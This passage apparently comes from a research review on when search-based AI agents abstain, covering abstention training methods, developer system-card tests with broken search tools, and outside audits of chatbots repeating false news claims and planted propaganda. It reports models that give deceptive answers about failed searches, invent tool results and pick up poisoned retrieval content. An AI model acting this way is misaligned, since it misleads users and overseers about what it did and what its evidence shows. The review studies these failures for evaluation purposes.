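AWA-RL and BAPO both determine when the agent should abstain by checking whether it can answer the question. In *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) object that such training bases the boundary between answering and abstaining on what the model knows, and never teaches it what to do when the supporting passage is absent. Such an agent might learn that questions about obscure films are hard and refuse them even when a retrieved passage gives Bong's year of birth. It might also keep answering an easy question when the evidence is missing.

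Zhou and colleagues' experiments with fine-tuning support the first worry. They used R-tuning, which trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it can't answer from memory. When one of ten passages was useful, this training lowered the share of Qwen2.5-7B's responses that were correct answers or proper refusals from 86.3% to 83.0%. A second method added irrelevant passages to the training examples but still based the target response on whether the model could answer from memory. It raised the same measure from 29.0% to 62.0% when all ten passages were irrelevant, but lowered it from 86.3% to 78.7% when one was useful. They conclude that the tuned models tend to ignore the useful passage and refuse questions they can't answer from memory.

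Liu and colleagues had argued months earlier, when they introduced BAPO, that a search agent's limits depend on how it plans, what it retrieves and how it reasons about the results, rather than being fixed in its memory. This is a reasonable description of BAPO. If the collection lacks the answer and the model doesn't know it, all eight attempts fail and the training correctly rewards abstention.

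But the reward still can't separate a failed search from other kinds of failure. If the agent retrieves the right page every time but always misreads it, BAPO rewards it for abstaining despite sufficient evidence. If the agent remembers the answer, BAPO never rewards it for noticing that the answer is missing from the passages. *REIN* (2026), which uses a similar reward, states that the boundary depends on the current model, the number of attempts and the sampling settings. Liu and colleagues tested BAPO's refusals by checking whether an ordinarily trained agent could answer the same questions in five attempts. That agent failed on about 77% of the questions that the 7-billion-parameter BAPO agent refused. This shows that the BAPO agent mostly refused hard questions, but not that it noticed anything about its passages.

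A better test is to remove the evidence after training and see whether the agent refuses more often. *EchoSpec* ran this test on AWA-RL's released agent, which abstained on none of the questions. This is surprising because the agent refused 19% of questions in AWA-RL's own study. Different prompts or settings may partly explain the discrepancy. *EchoSpec* did not test BAPO.

Li and colleagues instead base the training on the passages. Each training question appears three times: with supporting passages, with supporting and distracting passages, and with only distracting ones. The model, Qwen3-8B, learns to give the answer in the first two cases and to reply "Insufficient information" in the third. On four question sets, this cut the share of unsupported questions the model answered from 100% to 0%, while accuracy on supported questions stayed at 66%. The distracting passages had to match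 the question, because when the third case used passages from other questions, the model still answered 67% of the unsupported questions.

The perfect score may overstate the model's ability to detect missing evidence, because the tests removed evidence in much the same way as the training did. The model may have learned to recognise a list of distractors, much as Chen and colleagues found that a method can detect deleted evidence by counting passages. Such a shortcut is less likely given that the training also worked on real misses by a dense retriever on TriviaQA, where the model answered fewer than 1% of the unsupported questions. However, TriviaQA questions seldom require linking several facts. The study also reports that the model could handle 87% of cases with at most 10% errors. That figure must count correct refusals as handled, because half of the cases had no support and the model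 refused all of them.

*EchoSpec* also trains on collections with the evidence deleted, but its agents search for themselves, and the results are less clear. The Qwen2.5-7B version abstained on 37.6% of questions when the evidence was deleted and on 27.8% when it was present, a gap of about 10 points that is no wider than for some models without this training. The Llama 3.1 version did better, abstaining on 52.5% and 25.0% respectively, but this result comes from a single training run. An agent can also fail to find evidence that is present, which looks the same to it as a deletion, so some of the abstentions with the evidence present may have been the right response to a failed search.

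## Observations of released search systems

Most of the experiments so far used open models with a few billion parameters, which are much weaker than the models in current search products. Evidence about the products comes from their developers and from outside auditors. Developers describe how they tested each major model in a document called a system card. Their search tests mostly cover tools that visibly break, while many outside audits test how systems handle false claims in the news. Neither provides much evidence about searches that work normally and return relevant pages without the answer, which is where an agent most needs a predictor.

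### When the search tool breaks

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test called Broken Search Tool, in which the model gets a task that would normally require a search but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. In a slightly updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed nearly three times as often as GPT-6 Luna.

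These ratios show a large relative improvement, but a tenfold drop could be from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%. A model can also pass the test without abstaining if it answers from memory and mentions that it couldn't search. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions its products use to discourage deceptive answers, so the products may do better.

Two earlier system cards report how often models answered deceptively in a similar test, in which every call to the browsing tool returns an error or the tool is disabled. An answer counts as deceptive if it misrepresents what the model did or how it reasoned. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports rates of 9.1% for GPT-5.2 and 9.4% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports 11% for GPT-5 and 61% for the older o3.

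Training probably explains much of the drop from 61% to 11%. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks with disabled tools and error codes, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish them. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a set of questions that are underspecified, badly posed or impossible to answer. GPT-5 abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, compared with 44% for o3. The two tests measure different things, but the results suggest that a model can learn to report a broken tool without becoming much better at recognising a question it can't answer. A retriever that returns useless passages gives no error code, so this kind of training may not help a model recognise that retrieval has failed.

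A strict output format can also discourage abstention. In another GPT-5.2 test, OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts. GPT-5.2 made up an answer 54% of the time when the output format was lenient and 88.8% when it was strict, such as only an integer. For GPT-5.1, the rate was about 34% either way. Requiring a search agent to return a single date or number may cause the same problem, so developers should probably allow "not found" as a valid value.

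*Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's summary of its results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a set of 500 prompts that require tools the model doesn't have, such as those for running code or querying a database. Mythos Preview avoided inventing a result in 84.8% of cases. The listed tools don't include web search, so this is only indirect evidence about search.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the new model is less likely than its predecessors to invent inputs or falsely claim to have completed a task. However, on factual questions it must answer from memory, it abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. A model can therefore get better at flagging missing inputs while also guessing more often.

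Tools can also fail partway. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) collects bug reports from users of a coding assistant. In one report, the model invented tool output when a batch of calls stopped partway or appeared empty. Bug reports can't show how common this is, but they are a reason to test partial failures as well as complete ones.

### When the search tool works

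SimpleQA contains about four thousand factual questions with short answers. In OpenAI's test of ChatGPT agent, which can always browse the web, the agent answered 91.4% correctly and 7.9% incorrectly, so it declined fewer than 1%. When it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about 92% of the time rather than declining.

With so few errors, a predictor that caught half of the wrong answers and blocked 5% of the correct ones would prevent about 40 wrong answers per 1,000 questions and lose about 46 correct ones. This tradeoff might be worthwhile for medical questions, but few people would want it for trivia.

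Other questions produce far more errors. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites an audit by Columbia University's Tow Center, which gave each search tool an excerpt from a news article and asked it to identify the article, its publisher, its date and its web address. The Tow Center chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article among the first three results. ChatGPT Search was the only tool to answer all 200 queries, and it was completely right on 28% and completely wrong on 57%. Perplexity had the lowest failure rate, at 37%.

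The evidence was therefore easy to find with an ordinary search engine, although some publishers block AI companies' crawlers. A tool that couldn't reach an article could have reported that. The high error rate may also be partly due to the unusual task, since few users ask a search assistant for the source of a quotation and then check four details about it.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers to typical news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. The assistants refused only about 0.5% of the questions. A sourcing problem doesn't always mean that the search failed, because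 an assistant can find the right article and then attribute the information to another one.

### False claims and fewer refusals

NewsGuard, which rates news sites and licenses its data to AI developers and others, repeatedly audits chatbots for false claims. For its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), it tested 11 chatbots on 10 false claims circulating online, and the chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time. For the next round, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026), it tested the same 11 chatbots on 10 claims then in the news. Because the claims follow the news, a change in the rate between rounds may reflect easier or harder claims rather than changes in the chatbots.

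An earlier comparison is more useful here because it counted refusals. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025) quotes the rates for 10 chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025. The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting the other two rows.

| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
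| Rejected the false claim | 51% | 65% |

The headline result in NewsGuard (2025) was that false answers from chatbots had nearly doubled, but the chatbots also rejected false claims more often. NewsGuard's monthly reports count both false answers and refusals to answer as failures, and by that measure the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%.

Which year's chatbots did better depends on how harmful a false answer is. If a chatbot gets 1 point for rejecting a false claim, 0 for refusing to answer and −λ for repeating the claim, the 2024 chatbots score 51 − 18λ per 100 questions and the 2025 chatbots score 65 − 35λ. The 2025 chatbots do better only if λ is below about 0.82. So if repeating a false claim does at least as much harm as rejecting one does good, the 2024 chatbots are better, even though they refused more often.

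According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), chatbots became both more useful and more likely to spread misinformation because developers had made them decline less often and had given them access to the web. Neither change explains Perplexity's results. Perplexity was already a search product in 2024, when, according to The Decoder, it rejected every false claim in the test, so it hadn't declined to answer any of them. A year later, it repeated false claims almost half the time. Its model, its sources or the claims themselves must have made the difference, but the published rates don't show which.

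The scores for individual chatbots also come from small samples. Each chatbot gets three prompts for each of 10 claims: a neutral question, a leading question and a request from someone who wants to spread the claim. That makes 30 answers, so Claude's 10% error rate in August 2025 means three false answers and Gemini's 16.67% means five. Even if the 30 answers were independent, the 95% interval for Claude would run from about 2% to 27%. The third kind of prompt also tests whether a chatbot will help to spread misinformation, which has little to do with whether its search found good evidence.

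The same problem affects *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), which tested whether voice assistants would produce audio of false claims. ChatGPT Voice did so 45% of the time and Gemini Live 50%, while Amazon's Alexa+ always declined. *Risky AI* concludes that access to accurate news sources can prevent false claims. That may be true, but Alexa+ could also have declined because of a rule about what it reads aloud. Testing it with and without the news sources would show whether they made the difference.

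Newer results are more encouraging. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) found that chatbots failed less often than ordinary search engines. A chatbot failed if it repeated a false narrative, accepted the false premise of a question, or otherwise failed to challenge the narrative. A search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information.

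The search engines arguably had the easier test, because a results page with nine false links and one accurate link would pass, while a chatbot that read all ten pages could still repeat the false version. The chatbots may have done better because they searched more than once, or because they had learned in training that the claims were false. The small models that read planted passages had little such knowledge to draw on, so their results may be a poor guide to how a frontier model handles well-known propaganda, though a better one for obscure or recent claims, which its training is less likely to have covered.

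### When few reliable pages exist

A data void is a topic on which a search finds few or no reliable pages. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft introduced the term in 2018. Some voids are permanent because hardly anyone writes about the subject. Others last for a few hours after an event, when rumours spread before reporters have checked them.

In a June 2025 audit of 11 chatbots, NewsGuard found a failure rate of 40% and suggested that reliable information about breaking news was often scarce or late. The audit had no comparison group of false claims with plenty of accurate coverage, so its results can't be used to estimate how much the scarcity contributed. NewsGuard also counted refusals as failures, even though declining to answer may be the right response when no reliable page exists yet.

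People can also fill a data void on purpose. The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material, and some researchers suspect that its operators want chatbots to pick it up. *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh et al., Harvard's Misinformation Review, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok on claims the network had spread. About 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, often with a warning that the source was disputed. The researchers concluded that a lack of reliable coverage explained these references better than successful manipulation did.

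Planted material and missing journalism are hard to separate as explanations, because planting works best where there is little competition. The difference matters to a search engine's operator, who could block a known network but can't create the missing journalism. In both cases, most of the pages an agent retrieves support the same false claim.

QPP methods are poorly suited to detecting this. The Decoder describes a test question about whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep", a claim spread by a Russian influence operation. Suppose only 20 passages in a collection of a million mention Grosu, and all of them repeat the claim. The IDF of "Grosu" is 4.7, compared with 3 for "Cornell" in the earlier example. A predictor based on rare words would therefore give the query a high score because so few passages mention Grosu.

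SCQ would do slightly better because it also gives more weight to words that occur often in the collection. If each of the 20 passages names Grosu once, the word has an SCQ weight of 43, compared with 62 for the well-covered word in the earlier example. But if a propaganda network published 3,000 such passages, the weight would rise to 52 and SCQ would rate the query higher.

Sufficiency checks and result-based predictors would probably fail for the same reasons they fail when an attacker fills the result list with planted passages.

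In one respect, a data void is worse than a poisoned collection. Removing the planted passages from a poisoned list may leave a true one, but a void may contain nothing reliable, and rewording the query won't help. A developer could count the results from independent sites with a record of accurate reporting, and have the agent abstain or describe the claim as unconfirmed when there are none. For breaking news, the agent could also check when the first report appeared and search again later.

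### What auditors can see

Auditors who use a chatbot's ordinary interface see the answer and perhaps a few citations, but seldom the full list of results. A false answer might come from a bad search, a misreading of good pages or the model's memory. A refusal might come from a low retrieval score, the model's own reading of the pages or a company rule about elections. These audits therefore can't show whether a product uses QPP.

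Some of the missing information is available to developers. *ChatGPT-interpreted vs Raw* describes two ways of testing OpenAI's web search. The first is to ask the model how many sources it consulted and how current they seemed. The second is to record what the API returned, including whether the model called the search tool and the exact list of sources. The test's designer plans to report any discrepancy, such as the model claiming 12 sources when the API lists one.

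An auditor can't calculate NQC or WIG from a source list without retrieval scores, but could open the pages and label each one accurate or false. An audit of false claims could then report separate rates for searches that returned only false pages, searches that returned at least one accurate page, and answers given without a search. The results might not apply exactly to the consumer product, which may use a different model or search settings.

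Auditors could also learn something without the source list by asking the same question every few hours after a rumour starts. If an assistant declines at first and answers once reliable reports appear, it is probably responding to the evidence. If it repeats the rumour until a correction appears, it is relying on whatever the search returns.
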